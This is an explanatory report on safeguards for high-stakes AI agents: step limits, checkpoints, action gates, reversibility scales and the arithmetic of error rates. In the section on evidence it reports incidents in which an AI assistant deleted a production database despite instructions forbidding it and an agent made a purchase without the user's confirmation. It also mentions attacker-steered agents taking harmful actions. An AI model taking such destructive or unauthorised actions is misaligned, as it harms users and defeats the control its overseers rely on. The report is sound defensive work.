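# Practical safeguards for high-stakes AI deployment: limits on unchecked AI steps, verification checkpoints, deterministic systems and rapid intervention

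## What the safeguards are meant to prevent

Safeguards for high-stakes AI deployment are engineering measures that keep an AI system's error from turning into a wrong payment, a lost database or a wrong drug order. They matter most for AI agents, which are AI models that choose and carry out a series of actions through software tools, such as a database connection or a banking interface. A person can catch a chatbot's wrong answer before anything happens, but an agent may already have acted by the time someone notices its error. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that agent failures can do more harm because people have fewer chances to step in. It lists oversight and monitoring among the proposed remedies, but finds that no combination of methods yet gives the reliability that critical domains require.

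### How an agent works

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent reads it, looks up the purchase order, compares quantities and prices, checks the delivery record and, in the last of 16 steps, orders a bank transfer.

Each step is one pass through a loop, described in *agent loop*, a guide for software developers from the AI company Anthropic. A program sends the model the task, a list of the available tools and the history so far. The model returns text, which may include a tool call (a request to run a named tool with particular inputs). If it does, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a response with no tool call. According to GitHub's *agent loop* documentation, the surrounding program is purely mechanical, and the model's output determines when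 the work stops.

Every result becomes input for the steps after it, so an amount misread at step 3 can still be wrong at step 16. The model has no direct access to the bank account. It produces a request that ordinary software executes, so a developer can defend against such errors by adding a check before the request is executed.

In many companies, different people order the goods, approve the invoice and release the money. An agent with access to email, procurement and payment systems can bring these separate controls under a single identity, as PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns.

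### Why its errors differ from ordinary software faults

A conventional program follows rules that people wrote. If it miscalculates a tax, it will usually make the same mistake again, so a programmer can reproduce the fault, find the line of code responsible and correct it. Some faults are intermittent or silent, which makes them harder to find. An AI model learns its behaviour from data, so there is no equivalent line to correct when it makes a mistake.

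The same request can also produce different outputs. A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It gives each candidate token i a score zᵢ, and the software then draws a token at random with the probability that *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) states as

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is a setting called temperature. With two candidates scoring 2 and 1, the better one wins 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the software always takes the top candidate, so the output ought to repeat exactly. Often it does not, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, the size of the batch changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and rounding makes the order matter. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* illustrates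 this with a sum: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 on a computer, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The same article reports the laboratory's count of 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical requests to one large model.

Engineers can remove this variation, but the model then runs more slowly, by about 34% on average in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A repeatable model can also repeat a wrong answer, and a small change in the wording of an invoice may still change what the model does. This report therefore uses "deterministic system" more narrowly, to mean software that follows rules people wrote and always gives the same output for the same input and state.

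An AI agent's actions can also vary between runs of the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and this held for models released as late as mid-2026. An average score can hide this inconsistency. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent's success rate rose only from 88% to 91% when 100 tasks were rerun, but 15 outcomes changed, six from success to failure and nine from failure to success. Small differences can also grow into large ones. *MANGO Arena* (2026) put AI agents in charge of a simulated supply chain and measured how strongly the factory amplified swings in demand. The measure was 6.9 in one run and 113.4 in another with identical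 prompts, seeds and settings.

Clinical agents given identical inputs can place different orders from one run to the next, and a pass-or-fail score can miss the difference. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by running each task five times. With the larger of the study's two models at temperature 0.7, the agent placed an order in at least one run on 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs on all 43. On 28 of those tasks, a coded value, a dose or the substance to be tested changed. Both models were small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines, and the researchers say that none of their rates generalises.

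A conventional program that cannot find a purchase order will normally return an error code, but a model may return a plausible order number in the same tone as a correct one. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that human evaluators recognised errors less well as answers became more plausible and fluent. The model's stated confidence is a weak substitute for their judgement. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) collected models' confidence in each of four mutually exclusive answers, so the four figures should add up to 100%. When the answer under assessment appeared as the model's own, the totals ranged from roughly 198% to 315%.

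Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate noticeably better than earlier models' did. The newer models' confidence was also better at separating good runs from bad ones on customer-service tasks, but not on general research tasks. A company that wants to send only the doubtful invoices to a person needs confidence scores that make this separation.

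### Which actions are critical

Most of what an agent does needs little protection. An action is critical if it can cause serious harm or if it cannot be fully undone. Examples include payments, deletions and drug orders.

For reversibility, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, offer a five-level scale. The examples below apply it to the invoice agent.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
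|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside changed | Reading a purchase order |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state | Overwriting a private working file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a bounded cost | Cancelling a duplicate order for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Paying the wrong supplier, where the bank may get the money back |
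| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | Sending one supplier another supplier's prices |

Exact restoration is possible only if the earlier state is fully recorded, the agent or its user already has the authority to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed state. Waghmare and Sufi deliberately exclude severity from the scale because an action with a remedy can still hurt people before the remedy arrives. For example, an agent that wrongly suspends a hospital's supplier can lift the suspension in a second, but the hospital may already have missed a delivery.

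An email is hard to undo. Suppose the agent writes to a supplier that its invoice is approved, which takes one tool call. The company can delete its own copy and even wipe the agent's memory of sending it, but the supplier has still read it. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even where the sender can delete the stored message. *POLAR* (2026), which scores tool calls between 0 and 1 for how well they can be reversed, gives an external side effect a 0.

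A safeguard should treat any email leaving the company as critical, because simple software can detect that a message is going out but not how much damage it will do. This rule is stricter than the definition in *Revisable by Design* (2026), which calls an action irreversible only if no compensation exists or if the compensation costs too much. Many emails would count as compensable under that definition, since a second message can repair nearly all the harm from an error such as a wrong date. The check each email gets should therefore depend on how severe the harm is likely to be. Routine confirmations might need only a fixed template, while anything that discloses prices or accepts a debt might need a person's approval. An article on EngX, the online community of Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, also suggests letting the AI draft messages without the power to send them.

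The wide definition does interrupt harmless work more often. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs. A rule that required approval only for high-severity actions would have interrupted them 1,087 times, and their reversibility-based gate would have interrupted them 1,904 times. In 29 other runs, an attacker had steered the agent into a harmful action that the researchers could identify. The severity rule would have paused 9 of those actions and the gate all 29, although 11 of the gate's 29 pauses depend on treating web pages as a route by which data might leak.

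### Expected loss, and what each safeguard lowers

A single product ties the safeguards together:

expected loss per run = chance that a wrong critical action is proposed × chance that the checks let it through × damage done before it is stopped or undone

If the invoice agent has a 15% chance of proposing a wrong transfer, the checks have a 10% chance of letting it through, and a wrong transfer that gets through does $50,000 of damage, the expected loss is 0.15 × 0.10 × $50,000 = $750 a run. These values are invented for illustration. The 15% is high partly because a mistake at any of the 16 steps can lead to a wrong transfer.

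Several safeguards lower the chance of a wrong proposal. A company can limit the length of an AI-only chain, which is a run of consecutive steps chosen by AI with no check from outside the AI. It can also add checkpoints, where work stops for re-verification of the result so far. Re-verification means checking a result again, before anyone acts on it, against something other than the reasoning that produced it. It is best to check against a trusted source, which is a record or test that the organisation treats as authoritative and the AI cannot alter. For the invoice agent, that could be the company's own file of supplier bank accounts.

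Other safeguards lower the miss rate, which is the chance that a wrong proposal gets through. An action gate is a deterministic check that allows, blocks or escalates an action the AI proposes before it is carried out. With human approval, a person reviews the action at the same point. A backup controller is a simple, well-tested system that takes control when the AI is about to leave safe limits. In the payments office, it might freeze all transfers and switch to a fixed payment schedule.

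Detection and rapid intervention lower the damage, as does rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state known to be good. Speed matters because automation can repeat a mistake many times. EngX gives the example of one wrong decision applied to 5,000 support tickets. Some measures both stop errors and limit the damage from those they miss. For example, a gate that refuses any transfer above $5,000 blocks some wrong payments and caps the rest at $5,000.

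The product is exact only if the miss rate is measured on the wrong transfers this agent proposes and the damage is averaged over those that get through. A check that catches 90% of planted typing errors may catch a much smaller share of fluent, plausible errors.

The product doesn't account for false alarms, so an agent that never pays anybody scores a perfect zero. It is also an average. Losing $750 on every run and losing $50,000 on about one run in 67 give the same expected loss, but a small firm might survive only the steady losses. Rabanser and colleagues use a similar product, the probability of a violation times its severity, which they trace to Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 work. They keep it out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes.

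### What different kinds of evidence can show

A theorem holds for every case that meets its assumptions but proves nothing about other cases. For example, the arithmetic of the loss product is certain, but it doesn't determine the value of any term.

Undoing an AI agent's mistake by restoring a saved file can also erase good work. In a controlled experiment, Waghmare and Sufi used four test files in which a second person had edited a different paragraph after the agent's mistake. Restoring the whole saved file erased that person's work every time, while merging the versions preserved it. The experiment did not measure how often this happens in offices.

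A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, useful mainly for comparing systems. Its results are unreliable if the tasks or the scoring are flawed. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in one popular benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The benchmark behind the clinical study never sends an agent's order to the hospital record server. It reports success whenever the request is in a readable format, even if a real server would reject the order.

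Only records of real use can show how common something is. The largest set here is from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. The data cover one company's models, an AI model classified the actions, and Anthropic could not tell which were simulations. Commercial records need more caution. *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a vendor's claim to have stopped errors in $1 of every $48 of company payments, with duplicates making up about half of the errors by value. The figure suggests what wrong payments look like, but the vendor has an interest in errors being common, and the figure does not isolate payments made by AI agents.

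In two 2025 incidents cited by Rabanser and colleagues, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Incident reports show that a failure can happen, and sometimes how, but these two don't give a failure rate because nobody counted the runs in which nothing went wrong.

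## Limiting how many steps an AI takes without an outside check

If each of the invoice agent's 16 steps has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. If a perfect check clears the work after step 12, only the last four steps can still cause a payment error, and the chance falls to about 4%. This is the argument for limiting how many steps an agent takes without an outside check. The calculation rests on assumptions about how agents fail, and experiments since 2025 have contradicted some of them.

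### What counts as an AI-only chain

The length of an AI-only chain is the number of passes through the agent loop between outside checks. A check ends the chain only if a person or ordinary software compares the work with something the AI did not produce and can stop the job if the two disagree.

When the invoice agent retrieves a purchase order, its chain of unchecked steps continues, because the agent still decides how to read the order. If a separate program compares the invoice total with the order and halts on a mismatch, the chain ends for the total. It continues for the supplier's bank account number, which that program never examined.

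Chain length is the number of steps an AI takes without an outside check, so a 16-step job with a check after step 8 has a longest chain of 8. Running time is a different measure, since an agent waiting overnight for a supplier's reply takes no steps, while a busy one may take dozens in a few minutes. A spending cap limits money rather than steps, and a single step can use up the whole allowance. Letting a model read more text at once doesn't shorten its chain either. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) treats three properties as independent: the number of sequential decisions a task needs, the amount of text a model can take in, and the memory a system keeps between sessions.

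A chain of unchecked steps continues when one AI hands its work to another. Suppose one agent reads an invoice, another matches it to the order and a third pays it. If the first misreads the amount, the other two work from the wrong figure, just as a single agent would. A second AI that reviews the first one's work may catch some errors, but it may make the same mistakes. Counting steps per agent can also understate the total. If five agents take ten unchecked steps each in parallel and a payment depends on all five results, that payment depends on 50 unchecked steps.

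Steps also vary in size. An agent might change 200 records through 200 tool calls or write one script that changes them all. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5 could look up and add more than 2,100 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. A cap of ten turns would allow over 20,000 such additions. A limit on the number of steps therefore restricts an agent very little unless there is also a limit on what it can do in each step.

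### How turn limits work in practice

In software, the program that runs the loop counts each call to the model and stops when it reaches a maximum. Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, built an agent that used analysis tools to answer plain-English questions about source code. It could take up to ten steps, after which the program returned a "max steps" result instead of an answer. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, instead limits the time and tokens its test runs can use.

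A cap of this kind ends the work without checking it. If the invoice agent is allowed 10 steps and pays at step 9, the counter never reaches its maximum and nobody checks the payment. To limit how many steps the AI takes without an outside check, the program has to run a check when the counter reaches its maximum and reset the counter only if the work passes.

Stopping halfway can do damage too. If an agent is stopped after marking an invoice as paid but before ordering the transfer, the books will be wrong. The program running the agent should therefore save the state of the job so that a person can finish or reverse it.

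### The arithmetic behind a limit

Sinha and colleagues describe the usual model, which assumes that each step has the same probability p of being right, whatever happened before. It also assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake, so one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ.

Suppose a company requires a success rate of at least s. It needs pⁿ ≥ s. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) ≥ ln(s), and because ln(p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

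n ≤ H = ln(s) / ln(p)

H is the longest chain the company can allow. With p = 0.999 (a per-step error rate ε of 0.1%) and a required success rate of 99%, H is −0.01005 / −0.0010005, or about 10 steps. If a success rate of 50% is enough, H is about 693 steps.

| Per-step error rate | Limit for 99% success | Limit for 90% success | Limit for 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 step | 10 steps | 69 steps |
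| 0.1% | 10 steps | 105 steps | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 100 steps | 1,053 steps | 6,931 steps |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth makes the number of steps an AI can be allowed to take without a check about ten times larger. Sinha and colleagues stress that once a model is already accurate, small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of task it can finish. A limit worked out for last year's model may therefore be far too strict for this year's.

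The per-step error rate, p, is hard to estimate. If it is 0.1%, an agent will complete 1,000 steps without a mistake more than a third of the time, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that the rate is lower. A company needs about 3,000 checked steps with no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, and that result applies only to work similar to what it checked.

### Whether mistakes last

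Every step can fail, but the claim that failures persist is weaker, because agents repair some of their own mistakes. For example, a coding agent runs its program, sees an error message and tries again. METR describes its typical multi-hour task as repeated debugging, where each fix exposes a new problem.

If an agent notices and fixes a share c of its wrong steps in time, the error rate in the formula becomes ε × (1 − c). With ε = 0.1% and nine in ten errors repaired, the limit for 99% success rises from 10 steps to about 100. Errors found too late, such as a wrong bank account number discovered after the transfer, don't count toward c.

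Telling a model to check itself is a poor substitute for outside feedback. Sinha and colleagues instructed models to re-validate their previous answer before every new step. Google's Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the extra text filled up their context (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and their accuracy collapsed sooner than it did without the re-checks. The versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models that reason before answering hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the re-check.

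### Errors that breed errors

The formula also assumes that p stays the same from the first step to the last. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that requires no planning or knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

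All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But for Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, the best of the first group tested, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per step to produce that result, far above the rate at the start, so accuracy on individual turns was falling as the task went on.

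The cause could have been the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models stayed nearly perfect, while smaller ones lost some accuracy because of the length. As the share of planted errors rose, accuracy fell further, including for very large models. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the way most consistent with what came before, so a history full of errors makes another error more likely.

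Models that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning. The accuracy of the Qwen3 reasoning models at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Most agents now run on reasoning models, so self-conditioning is a weaker argument for step limits than it was for the models of early 2025.

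This escape from self-conditioning is narrower than it sounds. The researchers scored each turn's addition on its own, regardless of whether the starting total was right. A steady score therefore shows that old errors did not cause new ones, but it doesn't show that the model found and corrected the old ones. The task also involves no tools or choices. The same researchers reviewed records of failed agents on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they caution that such judgements are subjective.

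Non-reasoning models improved when the researchers showed them only the most recent turns. This works for a running total, where the last figure contains everything needed for the next step, but it would be dangerous for an agent that must remember a supplier's warning from 30 steps earlier.

### Time horizons

Researchers can't count steps in a comparable way across real work, so they measure tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent should complete half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A five-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent can safely run. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

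The length of the tasks AI models can finish is growing fast. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

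The horizon shrinks sharply when the required success rate rises. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives figures from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026. The table shows the drop for three slightly older models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column gives the pⁿ model's prediction based on the 50% figure.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon under pⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
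| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 232 minutes |

The intervals are too wide for any single row to rule out the pⁿ model, but the model is off in the same direction in all three. An office that used the formula to calculate a safer length from Opus 4.6's 12 hours would have allowed more than three times too much time.

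The human times are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in them as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change their growth rate. Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Extending the horizon from 30 minutes to 5 hours is therefore a much bigger advance than extending it from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

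### The half-life debate

Ord (2025) brought the pⁿ model into this discussion in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

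Under this rule, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth (the ratio of 10 steps to 693). Ord found that the curve fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve, though it uses one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

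In February 2026 Ord changed his mind after later analyses fitted curves that allowed the risk of failure to rise or fall, and found that the best fit had a falling risk. He concluded that agents probably have no half-life and that their failure rates "systematically decline" as a task goes on. If that were right, each step in a long chain would be safer than the one before, and a strict limit would interrupt agents as they were becoming more reliable.

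*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data cannot support this conclusion. A success curve compares different tasks of different lengths, and some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half a constant 10%. The average risk in the first minute is 5.5%. By minute 31, nearly all attempts at the harder tasks have failed, so most of the remaining attempts are at easier tasks and the average risk is about 1.5%. The curve therefore suggests a falling risk, even though the risk within each task is constant. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao proves that curves of the usual shape can occur even when the risk rises within every task.

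Running the same task several times shows whether failures are random or specific to the task. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent only on the rest. Tasks of the same length therefore differ in difficulty, and a 50% success rate across them does not mean that each attempt has a 50% chance of success. Much of what looks like accumulating random error is a fixed inability to do particular tasks. An invoice agent may handle 49 suppliers correctly and misread the fiftieth every month, so an average p is misleading for that supplier.

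Even repeated runs depend on the assumption that the first steps of a long task are as easy as they would be on their own. Zhao tested this in four experiments, with the hypotheses and tests fixed in advance. The task was a chain of small calculations, each using the result of the one before. A Qwen3 reasoning model attempted each of 100 chains eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48, with the same first 24 steps in both versions. In the pilot, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed.

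The next two experiments on the same model found smaller drops, between 9.5 and 14 percentage points, than the 15.5 points in the first. In the fourth experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b lost 31.5 points on the first 48 steps when the task grew from 48 to 96 steps. The largest single cause was the longer list of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens for the Qwen3 model. So an agent's p can change with the length of the task, and an error rate measured on short test jobs may be too low even for the opening steps of a long one.

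Zhao then gave the Qwen3 model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value at step 24. Its error rates returned to those of a short task. Zhao notes that doing this in real use requires a verified intermediate value. The experiment used two small open models and one kind of arithmetic puzzle, so the result may not carry over to office work. Still, it suggests that a check should do more than pause the agent, and should give it a confirmed result and a fresh, short task without the whole history of the job.

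The dispute matters most for the high success rates that critical actions need. For Opus 4.6, extending Ord's constant rate from the 12-hour figure gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while the type of curve that METR fits, drawn through the 50% and 80% figures, gives about 19 seconds. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and the result would depend heavily on the method. A company therefore cannot use a published horizon to determine how many steps an AI can safely take without a check, and has to measure errors in its own work.

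### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest counterexample to a strict limit. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). MAKER made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering.

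The system treated each move as a separate job. A fresh call to the model received only the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move with the resulting position. The program collected several independent answers for each move and accepted the first one to get three votes ahead of every other. It also threw away any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, on the theory that such answers come from faulty reasoning.

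The value of voting can be worked out exactly. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and every wrong vote backs the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer gets k votes ahead. Swap right and wrong throughout, and the result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones and its mirror image has k fewer, so the original is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. As this holds for every such pair,

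chance of a correct step = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the chance of getting all n steps right is that number to the power n.

If each move has a 99% chance of being correct and there is no voting, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷. Requiring the winning answer to lead by 3 votes cuts the chance of a wrong step to about one in a million, and the whole run succeeds about 34% of the time. With a lead of 4, the chance of a wrong step falls to about one in 100 million and the run succeeds about 99% of the time. This takes roughly four model calls per step instead of one. In Meyerson and colleagues' run, the model's error rate was nearer to one in 1,000. At that rate, a lead of 3 gives the whole run about a 99.9% chance of success.

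Nothing outside the AI tested whether a move was right. The filter checked only length and format, and the rest of the program counted votes, so the AI-only chain was by definition over a million steps long. MAKER refutes the idea that a long chain must fail because of its length, but the horizon formula still holds because voting changes p. With a lead of 4 votes, the limit for 99% success rises from one step to about 965,000.

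Few business tasks meet the conditions that made this possible. Each move was one step, so the boundaries between steps were known in advance. The researchers supplied the strategy, and the model only had to carry it out. Voting also requires matching answers, so it works much better for "move disk 3 to peg 2" than for "decide whether this damaged delivery justifies part payment". If each job covered several moves, whole sequences would have to match, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per job.

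Voting helps only where the right answer is the most likely one, and a single step where it isn't can make the whole run fail. If the model is right 40% of the time on a step and makes the same mistake the other 60%, raising the required lead from one vote to three cuts the chance of a correct result from 40% to 23%.

The errors must also be nearly independent. In a trial on 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong in both of two separate attempts. But in the full run, when the researchers counted overlong answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than expected by chance. Discarding the suspect answers removed some of these shared errors, though one step still needed 18 rounds of voting. If a smudged 3 on an invoice looks like an 8, every vote could contain the same wrong reading, and requiring a larger lead would not correct it.

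Majority voting at each turn also improved a non-reasoning model only slightly in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task. One likely reason is that each MAKER call started from a clean description of the current position, while the running-sum model's context included its whole history.

### What a limit can and cannot do

Limiting how many steps an AI takes without an outside check leaves fewer steps in which an error can arise and spread before someone relies on the result. A cap on the number of turns also stops an agent that is repeating itself without making progress, like one in Sinha and colleagues' examples that kept rewording a shopping search and paging through irrelevant results. The safety each check adds depends on how many errors it catches, and frequent checks take time and money.

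Neither kind of limit helps when the first step causes the disaster. Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy up a customer database, and the agent begins by deleting the live copy. That chain is one step long, so it complies with any limit of one step or more. If that step goes wrong once in 1,000 jobs and the company runs 1,000 jobs a day, it should expect about one deletion a day. With p = 0.999 and a required success rate of 99.95%, the formula gives an H of half a step, so the agent may not take even one step unchecked. A check has to come immediately before any critical action, however few steps the agent has taken.

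There is little direct evidence on step limits. Sinha and colleagues, Zhao, and Meyerson and colleagues all used artificial puzzles. Narasimhan came closest to comparing more AI steps with fewer. With the larger Qwen model, a design in which the AI filled in a fixed form and ordinary code did the rest gave the right result in 58% of trials. The multi-step agent did so in 25% and used about eight times as many tokens. But the two designs differed in much more than step count, the models were from 2024, and the cap was always ten steps. None of these studies ran the same agent on real work under different step limits and counted both the wrong actions and the unfinished jobs. Until someone does, a limit of 5, 10 or 50 steps is an estimate based on the formula and a company's own error records.

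## Where to put checkpoints and what they cost

Every check takes time and money, but so does redoing the work that a late check rejects. A company that knows its agent's error rate per step and the price of a check can calculate the least expensive spacing between checks. The calculation assumes that the agent can redo rejected work, so it does not apply to irreversible actions.

### What makes a checkpoint

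A checkpoint consists of a saved state, a check, and a decision to accept the work or roll it back. Suppose the invoice agent has matched an invoice to its purchase order by step 8, and a separate program compares the totals. If they agree, the software saves the agent's history and the draft payment record as the new accepted state. If they differ, it restores the state from the previous checkpoint and the agent redoes the steps since then.

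A checkpoint has to save the state of the agent as well as its surroundings. In the system described in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's own state along with everything it changed. If the software reset only the records, the agent would continue from a history that still included the undone changes. The agent can request a review, but the system also schedules reviews because an agent may not notice that it is stuck or has misunderstood the cause of a problem.

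Unlike a checkpoint, a log records each step without stopping any of them. It can help people explain a wrong payment afterwards. A final review can stop the job, but if it finds a mistake made at step 3 of 16, the agent has to start again from the beginning. Developers also use "checkpoint" to mean a saved state that nothing has checked, which may contain errors.

### The checkpoint law

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculate how many model calls a job of n steps needs with a check after each segment of k steps. As in the pⁿ model, each step goes wrong independently with probability ε, and one wrong step spoils the rest of its segment. The check rejects every bad segment and accepts every good one. Each step takes one model call, and each check takes the equivalent of c calls.

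One attempt at a segment costs k + c. It passes only if all k steps are right, which has probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so the agent needs 1/(1 − ε)ᵏ attempts on average, just as a person needs six rolls on average to get a six. The job has n/k segments (assuming k divides n evenly), and the expected total cost is

T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)⁻ᵏ

To find the cheapest spacing, write β for −ln(1 − ε), which is close to ε when ε is small. Dividing T(k) by n and taking the logarithm gives ln(1 + c/k) + βk. The first term falls as checks become rarer, and the second rises because each failure destroys more work. The sum is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when k² + ck = c/β. Solving for k gives

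k* = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c)

If ε and cε are both small, k* is close to √(c/ε). Under this approximation, a check that costs four times as much should come half as often.

The table uses an error rate of 4.9% per step, which Zhao and colleagues measured for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on long arithmetic. The last two columns give the average number of model calls per step of a long job, including checks.

| Price of a check | Exact best spacing | Shortcut √(c/ε) | Cost per step at the best whole spacing | Cost per step if every step is checked |
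|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call | 4.0 steps | 4.5 steps | 1.5 calls | 2.1 calls |
| 4 calls | 7.1 steps | 9.0 steps | 2.2 calls | 5.3 calls |
| 16 calls | 11.6 steps | 18.1 steps | 4.3 calls | 17.9 calls |

The best whole-number spacings are 4, 7 and 12 steps. When a checkpoint takes 16 calls, cε is about 0.8, which is too large for the shortcut to be accurate. The shortcut then gives a spacing more than 50% longer than the exact one.

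Rough figures are enough for a company to benefit from this. With c = 4, checking every 5 or every 10 steps takes less than 4% more calls than checking every 7. Job length can matter more than the exact optimum. With c = 16 and only 16 steps to do, one check at the end takes 71.5 calls on average, compared with 75.6 for checks after steps 12 and 16.

Engineers have long used a similar rule, named after J. W. Young and Daly, to decide how often a computer should save its work in case of a crash. The Young-Daly interval is longer by a factor of √2 because a crash is noticed at once and destroys half an interval of work on average, whereas an agent's error stays hidden until the next check, so the whole segment is lost.

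### When the assumptions change

The square-root rule assumes that a check takes the same effort however many steps it covers. Comparing an invoice total with an order, for example, takes the same effort after 4 steps or 12. If a checker has to read every step, the effort grows with the number of steps. Zhao and colleagues show that when effort is purely proportional to length, checking after every step takes the least total effort, because grouping steps saves nothing on checks and increases the work lost to each error. If a check takes 4 calls plus half a call per step, the best spacing at the 4.9% error rate falls from about 7 steps to about 6.

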